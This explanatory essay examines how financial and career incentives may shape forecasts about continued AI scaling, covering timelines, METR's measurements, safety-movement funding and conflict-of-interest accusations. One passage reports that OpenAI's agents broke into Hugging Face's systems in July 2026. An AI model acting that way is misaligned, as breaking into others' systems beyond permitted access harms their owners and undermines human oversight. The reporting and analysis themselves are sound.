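# Incentives of AI safety advocates and their critics in the debate over continued AI scaling

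## The dispute over continued scaling and how interests can distort forecasts

For more than a decade, AI companies have improved their systems largely by scaling, which means spending more computing power, data and money on training and running them. Whether scaling will keep producing large gains is a technical question, but many of the people who argue about it in public stand to gain or lose depending on the answer. Some of them warn that rapidly improving AI could escape human control or kill a great many people, and their opponents accuse them of exaggerating the speed of progress because alarm brings in donations, attention and influence. People who say that AI has hit a "wall" are also accused of self-interest, since they may have investments, careers or policies that a slowdown would protect.

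### What "scaling continues" and "a wall" each claim

In 2017, researchers at the Chinese technology firm Baidu found that adding data and computing power improved image, speech and text models by mathematically predictable amounts. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, named these regularities "scaling laws" in 2020, according to Booth's *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (TIME, 2024). The technology newsletter Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* likens them to Moore's law, the old rule of thumb about how quickly computer chips improve, which is an observed pattern and a prediction that it will hold rather than a law of nature. People who think scaling continues expect the next big increase in spending to bring another big increase in ability, while those who believe in a wall, or plateau, think the large gains have stopped or soon will.

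Companies can use extra computing power at several stages, which causes a lot of confusion. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. In post-training, developers shape the model further with examples and rewards. Companies can also use more computing power when the model runs, as with reasoning models, which are built to work through a problem at length before answering. Gains from one stage can stop while another still produces them, so hitting a wall in pretraining would not necessarily stop AI progress as a whole. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, made this point to Booth in 2024. He said that scaling alone might not be enough and that each tenfold increase would need new ideas, but that overall progress need not slow.

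If scaling hit a wall, people who fear catastrophe would welcome it because, as Platformer noted, they would have more time to bring AI systems into line with human values and society would have more time to adapt. It is therefore slightly odd to accuse them of exaggerating the prospects for continued scaling, which they dread. People without that fear have other reasons to care. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2024 that if it could not produce more powerful models "we've failed deeply as a company". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once a leading believer in scaling, said that gains from bigger pretraining runs had levelled off. Booth pointed out that Sutskever's new company had less money and computing power than its rivals and would benefit if size mattered less. Governments have a stake too, because American restrictions on selling AI chips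 to China are based on the assumption that computing power will continue to determine who leads.

### Timelines, medians and modes

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability, and a "short" timeline puts that within a few years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, from November 2026, the blogger thezvi warned that people comparing timelines are often talking about different milestones. "Human-level AI" may mean a system that can write software or one that can do every job a person does at a computer, and the two could arrive years apart.

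Forecasters usually assign probabilities to many years and then quote one date, which may be the median or the mode. The median is the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened, and the mode is the most likely year. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2030, so two accurate news stories about the forecast could give dates three years apart.

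Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" arriving before 2029. The term roughly means an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that he and his co-authors now all expected it in 2027.

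### Who is arguing

Safety advocates are people and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. They include Kokotajlo and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who used to work at Google. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions published in September 2026 by the American public broadcaster WVIA, distinguishes these researchers and campaigners from effective altruists, who belong to a movement for doing the most good with money and time and supply much of the funding. The two groups overlap heavily.

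Their opponents have less in common with one another. Investors and officials who oppose regulation include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and the former White House adviser David Sacks. Most of this group want AI to advance quickly and think the fears are overblown. Researchers with rival approaches believe today's methods will fall short, and their own work would look more attractive to funders if scaling failed. Critics of AI hype include Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms AI already does and whose camp regards talk of superintelligence as a distraction from them, and writers who see AI as a powerful but "normal" technology. Another is Gary Marcus, an author who has warned since 2022 that the field could hit a wall. Finally, people who bet against AI shares, typically by borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less, make money from bad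 news about progress.

Many people fit none of these descriptions. The accelerationists in WVIA's guide expect enormous advances and are not worried by them. People can also worry without having short timelines. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how the gravest fears of many safety advocates used to concern a point perhaps a decade away. It also describes critics who take the risks seriously but doubt that AI will improve itself in a runaway process. People's claims do not always match their sponsors' interests, either. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* (November 2026), Richard Hanania counted himself among "those of us who think AI is a normal technology", and the post carried a paid notice from Mechanize, an AI company, inviting engineers to help build the most exciting technology of the age.

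### Three episodes: late 2024, August 2025 and 2026

In November 2024 three news organisations reported, within days of each other, signs that scaling was yielding smaller gains. The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's next big model, improved on its predecessor much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Sutskever on the pretraining plateau. Bloomberg, in a report that TechCentral republished, said that Google and Anthropic were also getting diminishing returns, and that Orion did poorly on coding questions its training had not covered. Marcus said the field had "hit a wall". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall", and an Anthropic spokesperson told Booth that the company had seen no departure from the scaling laws. By the end of the month Sparks, of Georgetown University's law school, thought the era of explosive growth might be ending (*Growing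 Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, 2024).

Two years later, OpenAI published data that partly settle who was right. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the "log-perplexity" of the company's models since 2022. This score measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, so lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has now fallen below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, fits a line to the data and finds that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* concludes from the same data that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from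 post-training and reasoning.

The 2024 reports seem to have been right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI, but people seem to have been wrong to conclude from them that AI as a whole was stalling. But the data come from only one company and a small test set, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on AI and computing power, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

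GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 to widespread disappointment. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, wrote that it had "landed with a thud", and that executives who had been promising AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that matches people at most mental work) had stopped using the term. Opponents of regulation soon used the disappointment politically. *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, in the newsletter Transformer, replied the next day that GPT-5's modest gains were a poor test of scaling, because each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times more computing power in pretraining than the one before, and GPT-5 had not.

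METR also found GPT-5 slightly above the existing trend on its main measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, GPT-5's time horizon was two hours and seventeen minutes. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. He had also seen good arguments for expecting much faster progress, which did not happen. Similarly, in 2024, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, got the impression from talks with staff at OpenAI and Anthropic that they had expected a model able to write a PhD thesis. In both years, people often reported that AI had fallen short of their hopes, and listeners took this to mean that progress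 had slowed.

In 2026 the argument turned to how much progress had sped up. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and in November published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) noted that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. METR also guessed that AI's help with research accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

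OpenAI's figures from the same month are more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, with people still central to the work. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a metric close to METR's. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its pretraining scores mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

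The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google falls far short of what the popular forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. He attributes this to the tests, because researchers need tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, and real work is messier. He also calls the forecasters honest. If he is right, they overshot because they lacked good data, and no one's interests are needed to explain the error.

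### How an interest can distort what the public hears

Interests can distort forecasts in three ways. A strategic statement is something a person does not quite believe but says because it is useful. In motivated reasoning, the person sincerely believes the claim, partly because it is convenient. A selection effect can occur without anyone being at fault. Each member of a group is sincere, but the group's views are lopsided because of who joins it or who gets heard.

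In a hypothetical case, the director of an institute that campaigns on AI risk tells a newspaper that AI will do most office work within three years. On the day the story runs, all three explanations fit equally well.

If she is speaking strategically, her private conduct will give her away. She tells friends that it will take ten years, gives longer dates to audiences she has no need to alarm, or turns down a bet at the odds her public forecast implies. (Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, accused Altman of this sort of thing in 2025, with the direction reversed. He said that Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" in order to avoid regulation while still building it.)

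If a forecaster is engaged in motivated reasoning, her private statements and bets will match her public forecast, but her bias will show in how she treats new evidence. She quickly accepts an impressive test result and spends months finding fault with a disappointing one. Over the years, she readily moves her predicted dates closer but rarely moves them back, and her errors all run in the same direction.

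If the distortion comes from a selection effect, she passes both tests. The institute attracts people who already had short timelines, and the reporter called her rather than the colleague who forecasts 2045. Detecting this requires surveying the whole field, not just the people quoted, including those who left or never applied, and finding out what the staff believed before they joined. The same checks apply to a fund manager who has bet against chip makers and says that scaling has hit a wall.

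The checks have limits. If a forecaster moves her dates later when progress disappoints and earlier when it recovers, that is good evidence against motivated reasoning. It is somewhat weaker evidence against strategy, because a calculating person might make the same revisions to protect her reputation. It is hardly evidence against selection, because the members of a group can all update with the facts and still have started from views that leaned one way.

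Whether more computing power will keep producing better models does not depend on who is paid to say so, and it is a mistake to reject an argument because of its author's interests. Interests do affect how much to trust someone's bare word, because a statement is informative only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it were it false. Suppose a listener thinks it 50% likely that scaling still works, and a chief executive who is raising money tells him that it does. If she would say so 95% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it was false, he should raise his estimate to about 51%. If he heard it instead from a speaker with nothing at stake, who would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, he should raise it to about 82%. This caution applies only to claims he has to take on trust. Anyone can examine OpenAI's published scores,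 but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers depend much more on METR's word in that case.

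## Donors, grants and company shares behind groups that warn of catastrophe

A charity that works on AI risk competes for donations with charities that work on malaria or pandemics, and its appeal sounds more urgent if dangerous AI is five years away than if it is fifty. If donors respond to urgency, groups that expect dangerous AI soon will hire more people and publish more than groups that expect it later, even if everyone in them is sincere. Critics have made this argument against safety advocates since at least 2019. It has become stronger as donations have grown and some donors have made fortunes from AI shares.

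### The "timelines scam" and the replies to it

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest nonprofits concerned with catastrophic AI risk, argued in a 2019 essay called "The AI Timelines Scam" that people in and around the AI field were under pressure to say that human-level AI was near. As a sign of how far the distortion had spread, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected extremely advanced AI within ten years. She did not mean that all of them were lying. In the discussion under the essay, she said that Bernie Madoff's pyramid scheme worked the same way however much he admitted to himself that it was a fraud. She also did not claim that the executives' bias showed AI to be far off.

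Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that he could imagine an equally convincing essay proving a bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party. He also objected to calling honest but biased reasoning a scam, and noted that most people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, while much of Taylor's evidence concerned business. Another commenter answered that nonprofits had even more reason than companies to call a technology dangerous, because think tanks and universities sell advice and frightened people want more of it. That seems right, but an incentive to stress danger is not an incentive to claim short timelines, since a think tank can also sell advice about a danger twenty years away.

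Alexander's reversed essay would have had material to draw on. One reader observed that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers at the time. Many of them remembered the "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed after the field had promised too much, and worried that another round of hype would end the same way. This gave them a financial reason to predict later dates.

Sarah Constantin, who had worried in the 2019 discussion about a coming crash in public opinion, returned to it six years later. She wrote that she had badly underestimated AI's practical importance and that the "boosters", whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated AI, although some of their arguments were bad. Being right does not mean the boosters had no such incentive, since people can be biased toward a conclusion that turns out to be correct.

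### Who gives, and to whom

Much of the money behind these groups comes from a few people. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, advises on grants that come mostly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund and helped found the Future of Life Institute. The institute got most of its money from Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million in 2021. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's small forecasting group, also relies on donations.

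The table lists some of Coefficient Giving's larger grants. The amounts come from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), from Epoch AI's *Funders* page, and from Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023).

| Recipient | What it does | Amount | When | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
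| OpenAI | AI company, then a nonprofit | $30 million | 2017 | Politico |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Technology policy research | $55 million, then $42 million | Before its 2019 launch; 2021 | Politico |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Places technology fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | Politico |
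| Center for AI Safety | Organised the 2023 letter on the "risk of extinction from AI" | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | Politico |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Runs forecasting tournaments | $6.3 million over three years | December 2022 | Schukraft |
| RAND | Policy research | $15.5 million, of which $10 million for biosecurity | April and May 2023 | Politico |
| Epoch AI | Measures trends in AI | $34.6 million in five grants | March 2025 to October 2026 | Epoch AI |

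Most of the money paid for policy research and measurement, which people can use to argue for either long or short timelines. None of these organisations became known for claiming that AI was a few years away.

Grants to groups that measure AI progress have risen steeply as that progress has sped up. Epoch AI received $8.5 million in April 2025, and its latest grant, in October 2026, was for $22.7 million. Funding has also grown at METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, which has different donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors brought together by the conference organisation TED. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. This growth is consistent with the view that raising alarm attracts money, but faster progress also gives these groups more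 to measure, and funding would have grown in the same way if donors were only responding to news about AI.

METR names as supporters the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the British government's AI Security Institute, and funds that pool several donors' money. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR refuses money from the companies whose models it evaluates and from their employees. It does accept access to their models and large amounts of free use. This dependence gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, regardless of its donors' views. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Epoch AI drew criticism for disclosing the arrangement only in December 2024, as OpenAI was announcing a high score on the test.

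Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Anthropic barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million or more that the group passed to the election committees it supports must have come from other donors, whom it has not named. Transformer, which is broadly sympathetic to AI safety, found this lack of disclosure awkward for a group whose leading demand is that AI companies be more open.

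### Shares in AI companies, and betting on one's own forecast

Donating to a safety group and owning shares in an AI company need separate treatment, even when the same person does both, because a donation leaves the donor poorer, while shares make their owner richer if the company does well.

Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In 2023 Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested to address the safety and security of advanced AI, and that any returns would go back into his philanthropy. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises Forbes reporting that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later estimated that it could be as much as 0.8% of the company. At the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026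 fundraising, it would be worth at most about $7.7 billion.

Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him "no personal benefit", which answers the charge that he is enriching himself. Grant recipients still have an interest in the shares, because the foundation has more to give away if the shares multiply in value.

It is hard to say what owning shares in an AI company should make a donor want the public to believe. Shareholders gain when investors expect scaling to continue, so they have reason to welcome talk of rapid progress. They stand to lose if governments force the company to slow down, as some groups backed by safety-minded donors are asking them to do. A purely commercial investor would pay people to say that AI is advancing quickly and that there is nothing to fear. Funding groups that warn of catastrophe makes commercial sense only if the warnings advertise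 the company's products or if rules hurt its competitors more than the company, and each of those claims needs its own evidence.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has the most direct financial interest in a short timeline. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than a billion dollars by 2025. He has staked a great deal on his public forecast, since he and his investors lose money if AI stalls, so he passes the betting test for strategic statements. But he also profits when other people come to share his view, because their buying raises the price of what he owns, and a forecast is harder to give up when one's firm depends on it. A fund manager who has bet against AI shares and says that AI progress is hitting a wall is in a similar position.

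### Accusations from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Politico became the first large news organisation to trace the money in detail. It documented the grants to OpenAI, CSET, Horizon, the Center for AI Safety and RAND, and found Horizon fellows in the offices of four senators involved in AI legislation. It also documented some close personal ties. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, who runs the company. A RAND employee had sent a proposal for licensing AI developers to about forty congressional staff and asked them to keep it off the public internet.

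Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that the network was distracting Congress from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the fear of catastrophe "speculative science fiction" that bordered on fearmongering.

Coefficient Giving's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the funder also supported people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which the funder said the fellowship would consider people who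 shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it expected no particular worldview. RAND and CSET both said funders had no control over their conclusions.

In 2023, critics complained that the money directed attention to remote dangers at the expense of present ones. Their complaint had almost nothing to do with short timelines. It supports the view that a funder can influence what Washington discusses by choosing who works there, but it is little evidence about whether the same funder rewards people for predicting short timelines.

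In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent a billion dollars on propaganda. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with catastrophic AI risk. Weiss-Blatt attributed more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who went to prison for fraud. She described the result as a top-down movement.

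Funding is concentrated among a few donors, which safety advocates do not seriously dispute. However, Weiss-Blatt's total covers money for studying or reducing the risk, including technical research, and Sacks treated all of it as advertising. As evidence that the advertising had worked, he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for the poll to show what caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism and sympathises with it, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If donors had shaped public opinion, one would expect more people to mention extinction. Coefficient Giving replied that it supported nonpartisan work on both AI's enormous potential and its "unprecedented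 risks".

The accusations of autumn 2026 concerned METR. In September, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he named METR as suitable. Two days later, the blogger Bass (2026) posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, which drew nearly five million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares finance both the foundations that support METR and journalism that promotes "AI Doom". He argued that METR therefore could not afford to let Anthropic fail, and wrote, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll."

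Protos reported the claims but said that it had not checked them. Some parts have support. Moskovitz's foundation does hold the shares, and Coefficient Giving's records show $3.7 million in grants to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The center acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025 but says that donors have no say in the reporting. The link to METR is weaker. Protos cites no grant to METR from Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, and METR's list of supporters includes several large foundations with no obvious stake in Anthropic, though money could still reach METR through a pooled fund. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies, which contradicts the claim that it is "on the payroll."

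Bass also said that Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets and does not list Anthropic by name. If the other assets have kept their value, a $7.7 billion stake would be a little under half of the total. That is still a large share to hold in one company, and it gives anyone who depends on the foundation a reason to hope that Anthropic thrives.

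By then the suspicion had spread well beyond Bass. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics were attacking several outside evaluators over their ties to effective altruism. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* raised a different concern about independence. AI companies choose who reviews them, and Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Under the final arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. The companies' influence over reviewers seems a more serious problem than the donors, because a company can quickly withdraw access, whereas any effect of Moskovitz's shares on METR's budget is indirect and uncertain.

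The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, went further and alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. Its account begins in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open letter from 1,300 laboratory employees followed, then a report by METR and the safety group Redwood Research on the break-in, then the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Amodei's essay came last. The newspaper's evidence consists of past jobs, shared donors, a marriage, old romances and timing. It stresses that The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his own statement from an account with no followers.

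Coxon had clearly arranged his publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do. None of this shows that a funder asked him to resign or that anyone planned the letter, the report and the essay together. The article prints no reply from the people it accuses, and some of it is wrong. It names Tallinn as the leader of the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark heads. It also counts a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, as a tie to effective altruism. The article does establish that many people in AI safety know one another and have worked for the same few organisations, which could produce a selection effect without any planning.

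Effective altruists have answered the autumn's attacks mainly by saying their movement is broader than AI. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development had received "much more money than AI" for many years. He gave no figures, and his claim concerns the movement as a whole. If he is right, the largest donors at least were not giving most of their money to the causes with the most alarming warnings.

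### Whether funders reward short timelines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and perhaps the best-known believer that advanced AI will kill everyone, accuses Coefficient Giving of the opposite bias. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), he asked insiders to refute his view that the funder had promoted predicted dates for advanced AI that were too late and risk estimates that were too low. His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked there and now works at METR. It estimated how much computing power a transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain and with evolution, and gave a median date of about 2050. He also cited a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at around 5%. Yudkowsky said the funder's staff had told him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on these views, and he suspected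 that other researchers had learned to say what the funder liked.

The replies mostly accepted his description of the funder's beliefs but disputed their effect. A researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre funded by Coefficient Giving agreed that around 2020 the funder's outlook amounted to a median timeline of about thirty years and a roughly 10% risk of ruin, but he denied that this changed much of what it funded. He also recalled being frustrated when a staff member would not give him an opinion, because the staff did not want grantees to adapt their beliefs to the funder's.

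Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said that most of the funder's spending on AI safety had targeted scenarios in which AI came sooner and was more dangerous than Yudkowsky's summary implied. He cited a 2016 statement by Karnofsky that a chance of more than 10% of such AI before 2036 was important to how highly he ranked the cause. Both men had benefited from the funder's money, so they had some reason to defend it. Yudkowsky still thought that people who fund work "just in case" get papers that tend to do more harm than good, and that the funder's respectability had made complacency more credible. Another participant recalled that the funder had considered giving MIRI up to $1.5 million but gave $0.5 million, partly because of the signal a larger grant would send.

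Shlegeris's point explains why a funder might favour work on short timelines without thinking them likely. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI arrives within ten years and an 80% chance that it comes later. If it comes later, many others will have time to work on the problem, and a grant today might do one unit of good. If it comes soon, few people will have worked on it, and the same grant might do ten. The expected good is 0.2 × 10 = 2 from preparing for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from preparing for late arrival, so this funder should give most of its money to people who prepare for short timelines.

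Coefficient Giving has also paid for challenges to its own views, through a 2023 contest for essays on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft reports that it received 135 entries and gave prizes to six, worth $225,000 in all. None of the six argued for an earlier arrival. One of the two top-prize winners argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years, and the other that human evolution gives no evidence for a sudden, dangerous leap in AI's abilities. Of the other four, one argued that AI was unlikely to deceive its developers by default, and another that training AI to imitate people was probably safe. The last two estimated the probability of catastrophe, one from past cases that seemed comparable and the other by treating uncertainty more carefully.

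The judges said that they did not endorse everything in the winning entries, and a contest that asks for challenges will reward some. The prizes were also much smaller than the grants in the table. The $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute is harder to dismiss. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity without specific funding from Coefficient Giving, which later gave the institute a further $75,000 because it considered the results the best recent challenge to its own outlook. Together with Cotra's report, this is fairly strong evidence that before 2023 the largest funder in the field did not punish people for forecasting late dates or low risks. It is much weaker evidence about the years since, when the funder's views may have changed and its grants to measurers have grown.

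### What a funding incentive predicts

If donations distort forecasts, researchers who predict 2028 should get more money than those who predict 2045 for similar work of similar quality, and a group that postpones its forecast should find it harder to raise money afterwards. Showing that people with short timelines get more money would not be enough, because a funder who doubts those timelines might still spend that way, as in the worked example. It would help to know whether funders kept supporting people after they postponed their forecasts. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, which is sceptical of short timelines, expects an AI crash to be financially disastrous but does not expect funding to run out. If that is right, safety groups have less to fear from admitting a mistake than their accusers suppose.

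The sharper prediction is that forecasters do not push their dates back after bad results, which motivated reasoning also predicts. Bass's version adds that the warnings should grow louder as Anthropic's shares rise, whatever the technology does. This is usually impossible to check, because the shares rise when the technology improves. The two briefly diverged in 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed people in August while Anthropic's valuation roughly tripled between March and September. Someone whose forecasts followed Anthropic's valuation had no reason to push the dates back that autumn.

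## Whether warnings of catastrophe help the AI companies

Critics have suggested that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies by advertising their product, drawing founders and investors into the field, and persuading governments to write rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. The warnings could have all these effects without any advocate intending them or having a financial stake in the companies. Anyone who claims that independent advocates mean to help the companies needs evidence about the advocates themselves, such as what they ask for and what they have lost because of their views.

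### Fear as advertising

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that AI companies always have a reason to say AGI is close, because investors' belief in that claim makes it easier to raise the enormous sums needed to build larger models. The institute says warnings about extinction often have the same effect, because they also present flawed systems as all-powerful and encourage the idea that the United States must keep such systems out of Chinese hands. It calls this a "Streisand effect", after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. The institute introduces the point with the word "coincidentally", so it is alleging a side effect rather than a plan.

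The institute also cites a 2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. If they are right, the warnings are exaggerated. But an exaggerated warning can still put customers off, and the institute doesn't estimate how much money or business the warnings brought in.

Events in the autumn of 2026 provide a rough test. On 8 September Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts viewed more than 100 million times. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. thezvi noted a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping it. Altman said it would be unwise for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of safety worries, although Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן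 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) said he might have planned the delay anyway. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which scaling depends, called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, which suggests he did not think they increased demand for its chips.

Anthropic listed its shares in November. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion in the offering and $1.3 trillion after the first day of trading. Some market estimates in September had reached about $2 trillion. The warnings of catastrophe did not frighten investors away, but these figures cannot show whether the warnings attracted any.

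thezvi argues that companies would not discourage their staff from talking about extinction if they thought such talk was good marketing. He says they do this mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic, so most of the people who speak openly have already left. The silence is far from complete. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

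A company may also welcome some warnings but not others. Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible AI company, and its image benefits when its chief executive calls AI dangerous and promises to handle it carefully. An employee who says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly" damages that image, so even a company that used fear as advertising would want to keep him quiet. Coxon's own testimony is better evidence against the theory that companies use fear this way. In the posts, which NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduced, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. A company using fear as advertising would instead play it up in public. Hubinger confirmed that the staff's fear was sincere, but the claim that they tone it down rests on Coxon's word.

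So executives' warnings may help their companies a little, particularly with investors. But the theory that such warnings are advertising does not explain what independent advocates say. Someone who wanted to sell AI would only praise its progress. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* recounts that Yudkowsky has called for a shutdown of all the large computer farms where companies train their most powerful models. That would put the companies he is supposedly advertising out of business.

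### Whether the advocates helped to found the companies

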